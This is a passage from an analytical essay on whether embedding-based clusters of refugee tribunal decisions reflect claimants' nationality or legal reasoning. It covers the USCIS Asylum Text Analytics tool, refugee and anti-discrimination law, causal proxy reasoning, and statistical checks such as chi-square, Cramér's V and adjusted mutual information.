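K-means can also get stuck on the worse split. If it starts from the issue centres while country is at ±2, each document is at a squared distance of 4 from its own centre and 8 from the other. No document changes cluster, so the algorithm stops with an error of 16, although splitting by country would give an error of 4. Freyaldenhoven makes a related point about topic mixtures. When documents sit tightly around a few common mixtures, k-means can stop at the grouping by mixture, but that need not be the only stopping point or the best one. Analysts usually address this by trying many starting points.

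The size of the groups matters as well as the distance between them. If 1,000 documents are at the ±2 positions, divided evenly by issue, but only 5% are Nigerian, splitting off the Nigerian cases reduces the squared error by 760, while splitting by issue reduces it by 1,000. At these distances, the Nigerian cases would have to make up about 7% of the collection for the split by country to reduce the error more.

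The Canadian analysis used two clusters, which can't give each of dozens of countries its own group, and most countries probably have too few cases to determine where the division falls. The embedding could therefore hold a lot of information about nationality even though Barale and colleagues report only modest leanings for Nigerian and Haitian cases. With twenty clusters, the same vectors might have produced a Nigerian cluster and a Haitian one.

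Clusters in real collections can form around the source of a text instead of its subject. Fan and colleagues combined 5,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress with 5,000 tweets by senators and used k-means to divide them into 25 clusters. Some clusters came mostly from one source, even though both sources covered subjects such as immigration. In a second test, they used bills and newspaper articles that experts had sorted into 21 policy categories, and measured purity, the extent to which each cluster contains a single category. With one small embedding model, purity rose from 0.35 to 0.51 after linear erasure removed the information about source. This is good evidence that source information had made the clusters match subject matter less closely. No one seems to have run an equivalent experiment on nationality in refugee decisions.

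### Long documents and late reasons

Whether a vector reflects the tribunal's reasons depends partly on where they appear in the text. If a 12,000-token decision gives its reasons in the last 3,000 tokens and the analyst cuts it off at the OpenAI model's limit of about 8,000, the remaining text includes the country's name from the first page but omits all the reasons.

Shorter documents aren't cut, but the narrative can still outweigh the reasons. If the reasons make up a tenth of the words and the vector is a plain average over the words, the reasons get a weight of 0.1 and the narrative gets 0.9. When two decisions differ as much in their narratives as in their reasons, the narratives contribute 81 times as much to the squared distance, because the weights are squared. A neural network can weight words unequally and could give the reasons more influence, but Barale and colleagues did not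 test whether theirs did.

Decision length also changes the effect of repeated country evidence. A standard passage of 1,000 words fills a third of a 3,000-word decision but only a tenth of a 10,000-word one, so short decisions that share the passage will tend to look more alike than long ones. But in Freyaldenhoven's model, longer documents have more influence on the word vectors, so countries whose cases produce long decisions would shape those vectors more.

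Embedding only the reasons would prevent cut-off endings and reduce the dilution. It would not remove nationality, because a tribunal's reasons have to mention the place it is sending someone, such as Lagos.

### Asylum Text Analytics

The US government looks for shared wording for another purpose, to detect fraud. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides asylum applications from people who are not in removal proceedings. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* describes a USCIS tool called Asylum Text Analytics, which scans the narrative sections of asylum forms for "common language patterns" to identify "plagiarism-based fraud". The entry lists clustering among the tool's techniques.

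A copy of the inventory printed on 13 January 2025 lists the tool's stage of development as "Operation and Maintenance". DHS had already archived the page, with a warning that archived content may not reflect current programs. The tool is probably fairly recent. In its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the USCIS Asylum Division* (2017), DHS answered "No" to the question of whether the project used technology to discover predictive patterns or anomalies. By 2022 the tool was on DHS's public list, according to Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*.

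The idea behind the tool is reasonable, because a preparer who sells the same invented story to fifty clients will leave fifty similar narratives that no officer could find by reading. But honest applications can share wording too. Yael Schacher of Refugees International, an advocacy group, suggests that a common pattern may just come from people without lawyers doing their best in a foreign language. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, is also concerned that AI may make more errors with applicants who do not write in their native language, but argues that more AI, with safeguards, could protect immigrants from human bias and political pressure.

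Nationality could affect the number of matches even if fraud were equally common in every group. In an invented example, two countries have 400 honest applicants each. Applicants from the first use four preparers with 100 clients each, and those from the second use 100 preparers with four clients each. The first country then has 19,800 pairs of applications with the same preparer, and the second has 600. If preparers reuse their phrases, a tool that looks for similar pairs will find far more of them among applicants from the first country. No public source shows how real applicants are divided among preparers.

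What happens after a match is also unclear. Mao, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Deportation*, write that the tool queries millions of applications to determine which are deemed fraudulent. The vaguer DHS entry refers to identifying fraud but does not explain whether a match counts as a finding or only as a reason for an officer to look more closely.

DHS does not appear to have published any test of the tool by nationality or language. In December 2022, Refugees International requested records on how the agency trained the tool, how officers used its reports, and how it affected different claimants. In June 2024, Mao and colleagues reported that DHS had published none of the impact assessments required for its AI systems. They also found that some USCIS entries disappeared from the inventory in November 2023 and were restored without explanation after one of the researchers asked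 about them. In December 2024, the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) released a letter asking how the program dealt with bias against non-native English speakers. Refugees International sued for the records on 20 December. Law360 lists the case, *Refugees International v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2024), under the Freedom of Information Act.

USCIS probably has most of the data such a test would need. The 2017 privacy assessment says the Asylum Division holds each applicant's nationality and languages, and may hold the names and organisations of preparers and interpreters. The agency could compare match rates across countries, then check how many of the matching applications came from the same preparer. To count the false matches, it would also need reliable findings on which of those applications were fraudulent.

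A newer DHS inventory includes a Text Analytics Data Science Sentence Similarity Model, according to *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Alma, a company that sells immigration services. The model looks for similar language across applications as a possible sign of fraud or of threats to security or public safety, and officers make the decisions. The model belongs to the directorate that runs the asylum program, so it may be the old tool under another name or its successor, but Alma does not explain the connection.

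The model's name suggests that it compares sentences by their embeddings. If so, it could match sentences with similar meanings even when nobody had copied anything. For example, two strangers who fled the same police raid would have good reason to describe it similarly.

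## When is nationality part of the legal reasoning?

Refugee law requires tribunals to consider nationality. Under Article 1A(2) of the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is a person outside their country of nationality who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. The person must also be unable to get that country's protection, or unwilling to seek it because of that fear. For a stateless person, the country where they used to live takes the place of the country of nationality.

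"Nationality" has two functions in this definition. It identifies the country where the tribunal must assess the danger, and it is one of the five possible reasons for persecution. As a reason, it covers more than citizenship and can include belonging to an ethnic or linguistic group.

Y.Z., the lead claimant in a 2015 case before Canada's Federal Court, was a citizen of Croatia who feared persecution as a Serb and as a gay man. Any decision on his claim has to discuss Croatia, because that is where Canada would send him. The word "Serb" describes part of why he feared persecution, and would matter in only some Croatian claims. Another claimant in the same case was a citizen of both Hungary and Romania and feared persecution over sexual orientation. Nationality was not a ground in that claim, but both countries were relevant because the Convention normally expects dual nationals to rely on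 either country's protection if they can.

### Why compatriots' decisions share wording

Grant and Rehaag say refugee adjudication is hard because the adjudicator has to judge how likely persecution is in a foreign country. Two Nigerian claimants who fear the same gang raise the same questions about the police in Benin City and safety in Lagos. A tribunal that reads the same reports for both will, and should, write similar paragraphs. If it calls Lagos safe in one decision and dangerous in the next, it should explain what changed.

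Some software uses nationality deliberately. *The Human in the Feedback Loop* (Kinchin, 2024) describes a "case matcher" at the Dutch immigration service that ranks earlier cases by the caseworker's search terms and can filter them by nationality. A caseworker who filters for Nigeria knows why all the results concern that country, but an analyst who sees a k-means cluster of Nigerian cases doesn't know why they were grouped together.

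Country evidence also goes out of date. Kinchin points out that a well-founded fear concerns the future, while algorithms learn from past cases. A 2012 paragraph about Lagos may have been what the law required at the time but be weak evidence of the danger in 2022. Two decisions that contain it would still look similar in a text analysis.

### The Somali topics in Denmark

The Danish topic model shows how a court ruling can produce country-linked wording. Jarlner used summaries of appeals decided between 2018 and 2020, including 267 from Afghanistan and 66 from Iraq besides the Somali cases. Across the collection, the Refugee Appeals Board upheld the first refusal in 567 cases and overturned it in 146.

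The method, a hierarchical stochastic block model, treats the collection as a network that links each summary to the words it contains. It finds groups of summaries and groups of words with similar links, without the number of groups being set in advance. Before fitting the model, Jarlner removed general legal words such as "assessment" and "decision", adding to the list after each trial run. Removing these words makes topics easier to read, but it may also give more influence to place names, which stay in.

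The history behind the two Somali topics began with *Sufi and Elmi v United Kingdom*, a 2011 European Court of Human Rights ruling on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. After the ruling, Denmark gave more Somalis residence permits because deporting them to southern and central Somalia would have violated its international obligations. In March 2019, a new section 19 of the Danish Aliens Act required the authorities to revoke a permit once the conditions that had justified it no longer existed, unless revocation would breach those obligations. By then, officials had changed their assessment of southern and central Somalia, so many cases came up for review.

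The topic about changed conditions therefore reflects a legal development as well as a country. Many of these people had fled general violence, so their protection depended more on the place than on anything they had done. Deleting "Somalia" and "south" from such a decision would remove part of the legal test.

The evidence for this reading is good but limited. Jarlner identified the reviews by reading the summaries that scored highest on the two topics, which are the clearest examples. Both topics were also more probable in 2019 than in other years, as expected if the new law led to the reviews. But if the Board decided more Somali cases in 2019, any topic about Somalia would have become more common that year. Comparing Somali cases from different years would help separate the two explanations.

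The most typical summaries in the same model's largest topic concerned men from both Afghanistan and Iraq, mostly Sunni Muslims without political ties, who feared that the Taliban or Islamic State would kill them as they had killed their fathers. The Board found their accounts inconsistent, vague or invented for the occasion. These summaries shared a type of story and a reason for refusal, so place names do not always determine how the model groups cases.

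### Outcomes also differ by nationality and language

*Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 8,000 summaries from the same Danish board, covering 2003 to 2020. Eritreans won nearly half of their appeals, and Syrians and Ethiopians also did relatively well. No appeal by a Moroccan or Libyan succeeded, although the number of applicants was not negligible.

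The authors do not treat these gaps as proof of bias. The summaries omit everyone who received asylum at the first attempt, and the Board does not publish all its decisions. More importantly, nationality can affect whether a person is in danger. The authors say further investigation is needed to establish whether lower risk explains the Moroccan and Libyan results.

American data show differences by language too. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) review a 2016 analysis by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Using statistical models, the office found that asylum outcomes varied with the applicant's nationality and language, as well as between courts and judges. An earlier study cited by Katsikouli and colleagues also reported that language had a substantial effect for applicants from English-, Spanish-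 and Arabic-speaking countries. A language effect could come from poor interpreting, or from speakers of the same language coming from places with similar dangers.

Success rates can differ widely between courts, even for one nationality. Between 2000 and 2004, Chinese applicants won 76% of their cases in Orlando and 7% in Atlanta. Auerbach and Sobel warn against reading such gaps as bias, since the two courts may have heard different kinds of cases. Still, the figures show that "Chinese" is too broad a category to indicate how much danger an applicant faces.

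Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, avoid the problem by never comparing nationalities. They expect grant rates to differ between countries, so they count cases as similar only if the applicants had the same nationality and a court in the same place decided them in the same five-year period. This is a sensible way to compare judges, but it can't detect a prejudice that all the judges share, because if every judge in a court refused every Haitian, their decisions in those cases would be perfectly consistent.

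### Direct and indirect discrimination

Article 3 of the Refugee Convention forbids states to discriminate by race, religion or country of origin when applying the Convention. Tribunals must therefore consider a person's country of origin without discriminating because of it. Discrimination law offers some help in distinguishing between the two.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages one group. Under EU law, such a rule can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

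*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a neutral rule had this effect. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency for student grants used an algorithm to score more than 350,000 students for the risk that they were receiving money they were not entitled to. The algorithm gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those living near their parents, and so disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

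The audit measured migration background with statistics on country of birth and country of origin. EU law treats both differently from nationality and ethnic origin. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in areas such as work, education and housing. It expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality, and does not affect the rules on entry and residence for people from outside the EU. The EU treaties prohibit nationality discrimination, but the Court of Justice has held that this ban does not cover unequal treatment between EU citizens and citizens of non-EU countries.

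Country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, which it said depends on several factors. If software grouped texts by the word "Bosnia", the people they mention might share a birthplace but differ in citizenship and ethnic origin. An analyst who calls this a "nationality cluster" hasn't identified which protected attribute, if any, it corresponds to.

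### Appeals from "safe" countries

Canada's constitutional guarantee of equality explicitly covers "national or ethnic origin". In *Y.Z. v Canada*, the Federal Court had to apply that guarantee to a law that openly distinguished between claimants by country.

From December 2012, the immigration minister could designate countries whose citizens would face a faster asylum procedure. For a country with at least 30 decided claims in a year, one trigger was that 75% of claims were refused, withdrawn or abandoned. Officials then reviewed conditions there before the minister decided. By the time of the hearing, the list had 42 countries. Their citizens still received a full first hearing, but if they lost, they could not appeal to the Refugee Appeal Division.

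The government argued that nationality was "simply a proxy" for the relative safety of the countries. This reverses the usual concern about proxies, in which an apparently neutral feature stands in for nationality. Justice Boswell rejected the argument because the law took no account of whether a country was safe for the individual claimant. After Hungary was designated, the acceptance rate for its claimants had risen to 44%, compared with about 38% for all claimants in 2013. The law already denied an appeal to anyone whose claim the first tribunal had found baseless, so the extra bar affected only people with more serious claims.

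The court ruled that the bar violated the right to equality. It accepted that the government's aim was important, but found that the government had not shown that it needed to bar every appeal or that doing so deterred abuse. The judge struck down the provision with immediate effect. He rejected a separate argument based on the right to life, liberty and security, because there is no constitutional right to an appeal.

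The ruling does not prevent tribunals from using country evidence. The judge objected to letting a general view of a country override the assessment of an individual claim. He declined to decide whether the system for designating countries was constitutional. According to Amnesty International, the Federal Court struck down another rule in March 2019, which made claimants from designated countries wait longer for a risk assessment before removal. That May, the government took every country off the list. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Canada removes all countries from the Designated Country of Origin list* says the policy had not discouraged misuse or sped up processing.

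The bar on appeals probably also affected which texts exist. Until July 2015, the Appeal Division could not consider the merits of claims by Hungarians or Croatians. The division dismissed Y.Z.'s first appeal for lack of jurisdiction before he had time to complete it. Appeal decisions from those years should therefore contain few full discussions of Hungary, and an analyst could easily mistake this scarcity for a feature of Hungarian claims.

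### Three routes from nationality to wording

Nationality can influence the wording of a decision through the danger, through doubts about the claimant's honesty, or through the choice of judge. The trader and the student from the invented decisions illustrate all three:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Nationality → danger in the country → reasons | The trader is Nigerian, so the tribunal examines whether Lagos is safe for her and writes about Lagos. |
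| Nationality → doubts about credibility → reasons | The tribunal expects Nigerians to invent stories, seizes on small slips in the student's dates and writes "inconsistent". |
| Nationality → assigned judge → stock text | The registry sends Nigerian files to one judge, who pastes the same paragraph on evidence into every decision. |

Nationality can affect credibility findings even when the judge is not prejudiced. If few good interpreters speak the student's language, mistranslated dates can make an honest account look false. Katsikouli and colleagues mention imprecise interpretation, distrust of the authorities and trauma as possible reasons for flawed testimony. Their software detected references to discrepancies in nearly 40% of the Danish summaries.

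Stock text is harmless in itself, but the choice of judge may harm some applicants. Auerbach and Sobel compared American judges with colleagues who could have heard the same case on the same day. In New York, an applicant's estimated chance of asylum differed by an average of 21 percentage points between the assigned judge and such a colleague. In West Los Angeles, where judges granted only 8.8% of applications, the difference was 5.8 points. Auerbach and Sobel conclude that disparities are limited overall, but 21 points is a large difference for an applicant in New York. If a registry sent one nationality's cases mostly to stricter judges, those applicants would do worse even if each judge treated all nationalities alike.

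### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define terms for judging such routes. They use causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they tended to apply to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts gender's influence on department choice as non-discriminatory can treat that choice as a resolving variable.

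In their framework, a proxy is something that the protected attribute influences and that we think should not affect the result. They distinguish a sceptic, who objects to every route from the attribute to the result unless it passes through a resolving variable, from a benevolent observer, who allows every route unless it passes through a proxy.

If an analyst labels danger in the country as a resolving variable and stock text as a proxy, the sceptic and the benevolent observer agree about the routes through both. They disagree about the route through credibility, which contains neither a resolving variable nor a proxy. The sceptic wants a justification for that route, while the benevolent observer accepts it without one. The graph can't be used to decide between them. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes the labelling of variables as a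 deliberate judgement that depends on the context.

Once the analyst has chosen a proxy, there is an exact criterion for whether it affects a result *R*, such as the cluster a decision lands in:

$$\Pr(R \mid do(P=p)) = \Pr(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'$$

Here *do* means setting the proxy *P* to a value by intervention, for example by inserting or deleting the judge's stock paragraph. If the paragraph influences the other features, leaving it out of the model's input does not remove all of its effect. In the simplest linear case, where the paragraph changes a feature *X* by β, the analyst can use *X* − β*P* instead of *X*.

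The difficulty is finding β. Suppose there are 100 Nigerian and 100 Mexican decisions, and *X* counts the word "relocate". For legal reasons, the word appears six times in each Nigerian decision and once in each Mexican one. A judge's stock paragraph, which appears in 80 Nigerian and 20 Mexican decisions, adds two more uses. Decisions with the paragraph then average seven uses, and those without it average two. An analyst who subtracted the difference of five would remove legal content too, because the paragraph accounts for only two of those uses. The other three come from the larger share of Nigerian cases among the decisions that contain the paragraph.

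Chockler and Halpern (2021) argue that proxies are not always effects of the protected attribute, and that dealing with them would be easy if they were. Mother tongue is a plausible counterexample. Nigerian citizenship does not cause anyone to speak Yoruba, but family and birthplace influence both, so a remark about a Yoruba interpreter can still reveal nationality.

A more practical problem is that one word can lie on several paths. "Lagos" may appear in a finding that the trader could live there safely, in a remark that the student gave two dates for his arrest there, and in a summary that a judge reuses in every Nigerian case. Labelling the word itself as either resolving or a proxy would be wrong for some of these uses. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge each path separately, which they call tedious in practice.

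### What if the recorded reasons are biased?

Treating danger in the country as a resolving variable assumes that the tribunal assessed it honestly, but the analyst sees only what the tribunal wrote. In one country's tribunals, judges might often write "relocate" and refuse Nigerians because many of them have a safe city to go to. In another's, judges might write "relocate" because they want to refuse Nigerians, whether or not such a city exists. The records of nationality, wording and outcome could be identical. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that data on such variables alone cannot always show whether a predictor discriminates in a way that no resolving variable justifies.

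*Y.Z. v Canada* gives some reason to take the objection seriously. The first tribunal believed Y.Z. but refused his claim because it thought Croatia could protect him, and the Federal Court later found that conclusion unreasonable. The case shows that a tribunal's stated view of a country can be poorly founded, though it doesn't show prejudice. The rules for designating countries could also have made bias look like evidence. If prejudice had raised the refusal rate for Hungarians, the higher rate would have helped put Hungary on a list of supposedly safe countries.

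Comparing judges with one another won't solve this problem. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that their method would miss discrimination if all the judges discriminated in the same way.

Decisions evidently respond to evidence and legal rules, however, so it would go too far to dismiss written reasons as a cover for attitudes to nationality. In the Danish summaries, Katsikouli and colleagues found that roughly twice as many applicants received asylum when their torture claim had support as when it had none. Danish practice towards Somalis also changed after a court ruling and again after a new law. But a tribunal could take medical evidence into account for every applicant and still demand more of it from Nigerians.

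Testing for that requires information from outside the decisions. Recordings of hearings could show whether the student changed his dates or the interpreter got them wrong. Independent reports could show whether Lagos was safe for someone like the trader. Katsikouli and colleagues suggest reading cases closely and using comparable data from other countries. If Danish and Canadian tribunals described the same city very differently in the same year, different legal standards might explain their decisions but not their disagreement about the facts.

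## How can an analyst test whether clusters follow nationality or law?

The simplest check on a finished set of clusters is a table with a row for each country and a column for each cluster. If nationality and cluster were unrelated, every country would split between the clusters in roughly the same proportions. The chi-square statistic measures how far the table departs from that pattern:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij} - E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

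Here *O* is the number of decisions from country *i* in cluster *j*. *E* is the number expected if country and cluster were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of decisions. A large χ² gives a small p-value, which means chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven table.

The test needs enough decisions per country. SciPy's manual page for *chi2_contingency*, a common implementation, quotes a guideline of at least 5 observed and 5 expected decisions in every cell. In the Canadian study, cluster 1 held about 40% of the collection, so a country would need at least 13 decisions to have an expected count of at least 5 there. An analyst can merge rarer countries into regions, but a "West Africa" row could hide a difference between Nigeria and Ghana.

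### Why a small p-value says little

In a large collection, almost any difference is statistically significant, because χ² grows in proportion to the number of documents. Cramér's V removes that growth. For a table with *r* rows, *c* columns and *n* documents, MathWorld's *Cramér's V* gives it as

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\ c-1)}}$$

V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. An association in a two-by-two table is significant at the 5% level when χ² exceeds 3.84, which with 59,112 decisions requires a V of only about 0.008. If the two groups of claimants were the same size and so were the two clusters, the association would reach that level if 50.4% of one group and 49.6% of the other were in cluster 1.

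In the six-judge subset of 592 decisions, V has to reach 0.081 to be significant, ten times the threshold for the full collection. The same weak tendency could therefore be significant in the full collection but not in the subset. Barale and colleagues report p-values without effect sizes, so their finding of no significant association with gender or year is hard to interpret. Their percentages imply a substantial V of about 0.37 for outcomes, but they don't publish enough data to calculate V for countries.

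V can also be misleadingly low when a country is rare. Suppose that 3% of the Canadian decisions are Haitian and that 73% of those are in cluster 2, compared with 60% of the whole collection. V for Haitians against everyone else is then about 0.05. Even if every Haitian decision were in cluster 2, V would reach only 0.14. An analyst who looks only at V could miss a rare country whose decisions all fall in one cluster, so the percentages in the table matter too.

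When a table has many countries, chance pushes V up. With 50 countries and two clusters, unrelated labels would typically give a V of about 0.29 in 592 decisions, but only 0.03 in 59,112. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this. Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing a decision's country reduces the uncertainty about its cluster. scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score*, part of the manual for a machine-learning library, gives the adjusted version for two groupings *A* and *B*:

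$$\text{AMI} = \frac{\text{MI}(A,B) - E[\text{MI}]}{\text{avg}(H(A), H(B)) - E[\text{MI}]}$$

*E*[MI] is the average mutual information after random shuffling that keeps the group sizes fixed. *H* is entropy, which is higher when a grouping has more groups or groups of more equal size. The score is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) recommends it over the adjusted Rand index when the reference groups differ in size and some are small. Grouping a refugee collection by country usually produces such groups.

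The two measures can give very different values for the same clusters. If twenty countries of equal size were split between two clusters, ten wholly in each, V would be 1. AMI would be only about 0.38 with the library's default settings, because two clusters can't distinguish twenty countries. Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies instead of their average would raise AMI to 1.

### Two explanations for one table

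An analyst cannot tell from any of these numbers why a country's decisions tend to fall in a particular cluster. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 decisions, 500 each from countries A and B. Of A's decisions, 400 depend on internal relocation and 100 on credibility, and for B the numbers are reversed. If the clusters follow the issue, cluster 1 might contain 80% of relocation decisions and 20% of credibility decisions from each country, which comes to 68% of A's decisions and 32% of B's. Clusters that follow the country could produce the same 68% and 32%, but with those percentages applying to both issues.

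| Decisions | In cluster 1 if clusters follow issue | In cluster 1 if clusters follow country |
|---|---|---|
| A, relocation (400) | 320 (80%) | 272 (68%) |
| A, credibility (100) | 20 (20%) | 68 (68%) |
| B, relocation (100) | 80 (80%) | 32 (32%) |
| B, credibility (400) | 80 (20%) | 128 (32%) |
| All of A (500) | 340 (68%) | 340 (68%) |
| All of B (500) | 160 (32%) | 160 (32%) |

The cluster-by-country table is identical whether the clusters follow the issue or the country (χ² = 129.6, V = 0.36, AMI ≈ 0.09). The difference appears only when the analyst compares countries within each issue. Among relocation decisions, cluster 1 contains 80% of those from A and 80% of those from B if the clusters follow the issue, but 68% and 32% if the clusters follow the country.

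A table of clusters by legal issue is not a safe substitute. Even when the clusters follow country alone, cluster 1 contains 61% of the relocation decisions and 39% of the credibility decisions, because country A has more relocation cases. The resulting Cramér's V of 0.22 is highly significant in 1,000 decisions. So the significant link between clusters and legal grounds in the Canadian study doesn't establish that law influenced the clusters.

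With dozens of countries and issues, an analyst needs a single number for what remains within issues. Conditional mutual information provides one. It is the mutual information between cluster *C* and nationality *N* within each legal issue *l*, averaged according to the issue's share of the collection:

$$I(C;N \mid L) = \sum_{l} P(l)\, I(C;N \mid L=l)$$

In the example, the conditional mutual information is 0 when the clusters follow the issue and 0.043 when they follow the country, using natural logarithms. Without the division into issues, the mutual information is 0.066 in both cases. Small groups push the conditional figure above zero by chance, so the analyst can shuffle the country labels within each issue a thousand times and count how often the shuffled data produce a figure at least as high as the real one.

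The comparison treats differences in wording as acceptable when they arise because nationality affects which legal issue a document addresses. If a gap between nationalities remains within an issue, it may still come from legal content, such as different dangers in Lagos and Mérida that the label "relocation" doesn't record.

### Errors in the issue labels

Comparing decisions within each issue can mislead if the issue labels are wrong. Suppose the clusters follow the issue in the same way as in the example, but the labelling software mislabels one decision in five at random. Among decisions labelled "relocation", 76% of A's are now in cluster 1, but only 50% of B's. This gap between the countries appears because more of B's are mislabelled credibility cases, even though country played no part in the clustering.

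AsyLex's labels for legal grounds are probably worse than that, because the extraction software was poor at finding those grounds. Using the labels to compare countries would likely produce false gaps wherever the countries differ in their mix of grounds.

Accurate labels can also be too coarse. Some relocation cases depend on whether the persecutors could trace the claimant, and others, the hardship cases, on whether the claimant could find work and housing in the new city. Suppose 80% of A's relocation cases and 20% of B's are about tracing, and cluster 1 contains 80% of the tracing cases and 20% of the hardship cases from either country. Then 68% of A's relocation decisions and 32% of B's are in cluster 1. The figures are the same as for clusters that follow country, but these clusters follow a legal distinction finer than the relocation label.

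Biased labels can hide a country effect as well as create one. If the analyst assigns the issues with a classifier built on the same embeddings as the clusters, both may depend on the same place names. In the extreme case, the classifier labels everything in cluster 1 "relocation" and everything in cluster 2 "credibility". Decisions with the same label are then always in the same cluster, so the analyst finds no gap between countries within an issue and mistakes clusters that follow country for legal categories. Having people label a sample of decisions by hand, without knowing the clusters, avoids this particular circularity.

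### Words that set the clusters apart

Lists of distinguishing words give a quick idea of what a cluster contains, but the ranking method affects which words rank highest. For example, if two clusters are the same size, "credible" might occur in 50% of the decisions in cluster 1 and 30% of those in cluster 2, while "Lagos" occurs in 8% and 2%. Ranking by the ratio of these percentages puts "Lagos" first, since it is four times as common in cluster 1. Ranking by chi-square puts "credible" first, with a Cramér's V of 0.20 against 0.14, because it appears in many more decisions.

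Analysts often drop rare words before making keyword lists, which would remove most place names. Barale and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the words in their keyword analysis, so a reader can't tell from their summary whether place names also distinguished the clusters.

An analyst can repeat the clustering using only decisions about claimants from one country, such as Nigeria. If "credible" still separates the clusters, they reflect something besides nationality. If the only remaining differences are between Lagos and Benin City, the separating wording is probably geographical. Someone still has to read the decisions to find out whether the cities matter to the reasons or appear only in the claimant's biography.

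### Do the clusters survive another run?

K-means and many other methods start from random choices, so an analyst should check whether a different random seed gives the same groups. The adjusted Rand index is a common measure of agreement between two runs. It is based on the number of document pairs that both runs put together or both put apart, corrected for chance, so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than expected at random. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a new topic-modelling method, reports that standard implementations often reach only about 0.72 between runs.

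*One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that draft clinical notes, found a similar average index, 0.727, when it clustered its findings with three seeds. The seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters. Changing the settings had a larger effect, and the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54 across 24 combinations. A group of 111 findings about allergies and medication stayed whole under only one combination. A reader who saw only the chosen result might take that group for a natural category.

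Sometimes the main pattern is more stable. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) reran k-means from 50 random starts on data about language models' reasoning. In 42 runs, most of the cases from a model left out of the clustering fell into the same cluster as in the original analysis.

The analyst should record the country percentages and the gap within issues for each run, as well as how well the runs agree, because agreement alone can miss the effect of nationality. K-means could separate two countries perfectly on every run because their place names are so distinctive. Two runs could also agree on most documents and disagree mainly about the Haitian ones.

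The analyst also needs to vary the number of clusters. Freyaldenhoven repeated the employment analysis of US metropolitan areas with seven numbers of clusters, from 2 to 10, and each time recalculated how well random groups of the same sizes would do. The text-based groups beat chance every time, but the ranking of the three methods that learned word vectors from the documents themselves kept changing. A claim about Haitian decisions that holds for two, five and twenty clusters would be more convincing than one that holds only for two.

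*FastAMI* (2023) explains that plain mutual information tends to rise with the number of clusters. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) largely fixes this when two clusterings are compared directly, but it still favours larger numbers of clusters when every clustering is compared with one fixed grouping, such as countries. A small rise in AMI between five clusters and twenty is therefore weak evidence that the finer clusters follow nationality more closely.

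Changing the embedding model is a tougher test than changing the seed, because it changes the distances between documents. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) used two embedding models to score machine-written descriptions of clusters and found broadly the same ranking of methods with both. This check is useful, but it kept the documents in the same clusters, so it was easier to pass than the one a refugee study needs. In the Canadian case, the analyst would have to embed all the decisions again, recluster them and recalculate the country table. Even if two models agreed, both might give place names too much weight, and the analyst would need to test the vectors themselves to find out.

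### Comparing within judge and year

Judges can confound the results in the same way as legal issues, because their stock paragraphs can act as a proxy for nationality. An analyst can check for this by comparing claimants from different countries who appeared before the same judge in the same year. If the judge's decisions for Chinese and Mexican claimants fall into the clusters in the same proportions, the judge's phrasing may explain the overall pattern. If the proportions differ, the phrasing can't fully explain it.

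The analyst should compare decisions from the same year, because both the law and the evidence about a country change. Comparing Nigerian decisions from 2005 with Haitian decisions from 2018 would mix the effect of nationality with the effect of thirteen years of new precedents and templates. In AsyLex, the analyst should also compare within each type of tribunal, since the collection probably includes immigration appeals.

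Each added condition leaves fewer decisions to compare. The busiest judge in Barale and colleagues' chart of outcomes has 325 decisions. If these were spread evenly over five years, four countries and two legal issues, each group would have about eight. A judge who hears claimants from only one country adds nothing to the comparison, so the result applies only to judges with mixed caseloads, who may not be typical.

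### Finding and testing a group on the same data

Clustering finds groups even in data that have none. An ordinary test for a difference between cluster averages is then unreliable, because the algorithm creates such a difference by putting similar items together (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020, *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*). In simulations with no true difference between clusters, a standard test found one in 85% to 100% of runs (Chen and Gao, 2026, *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*).

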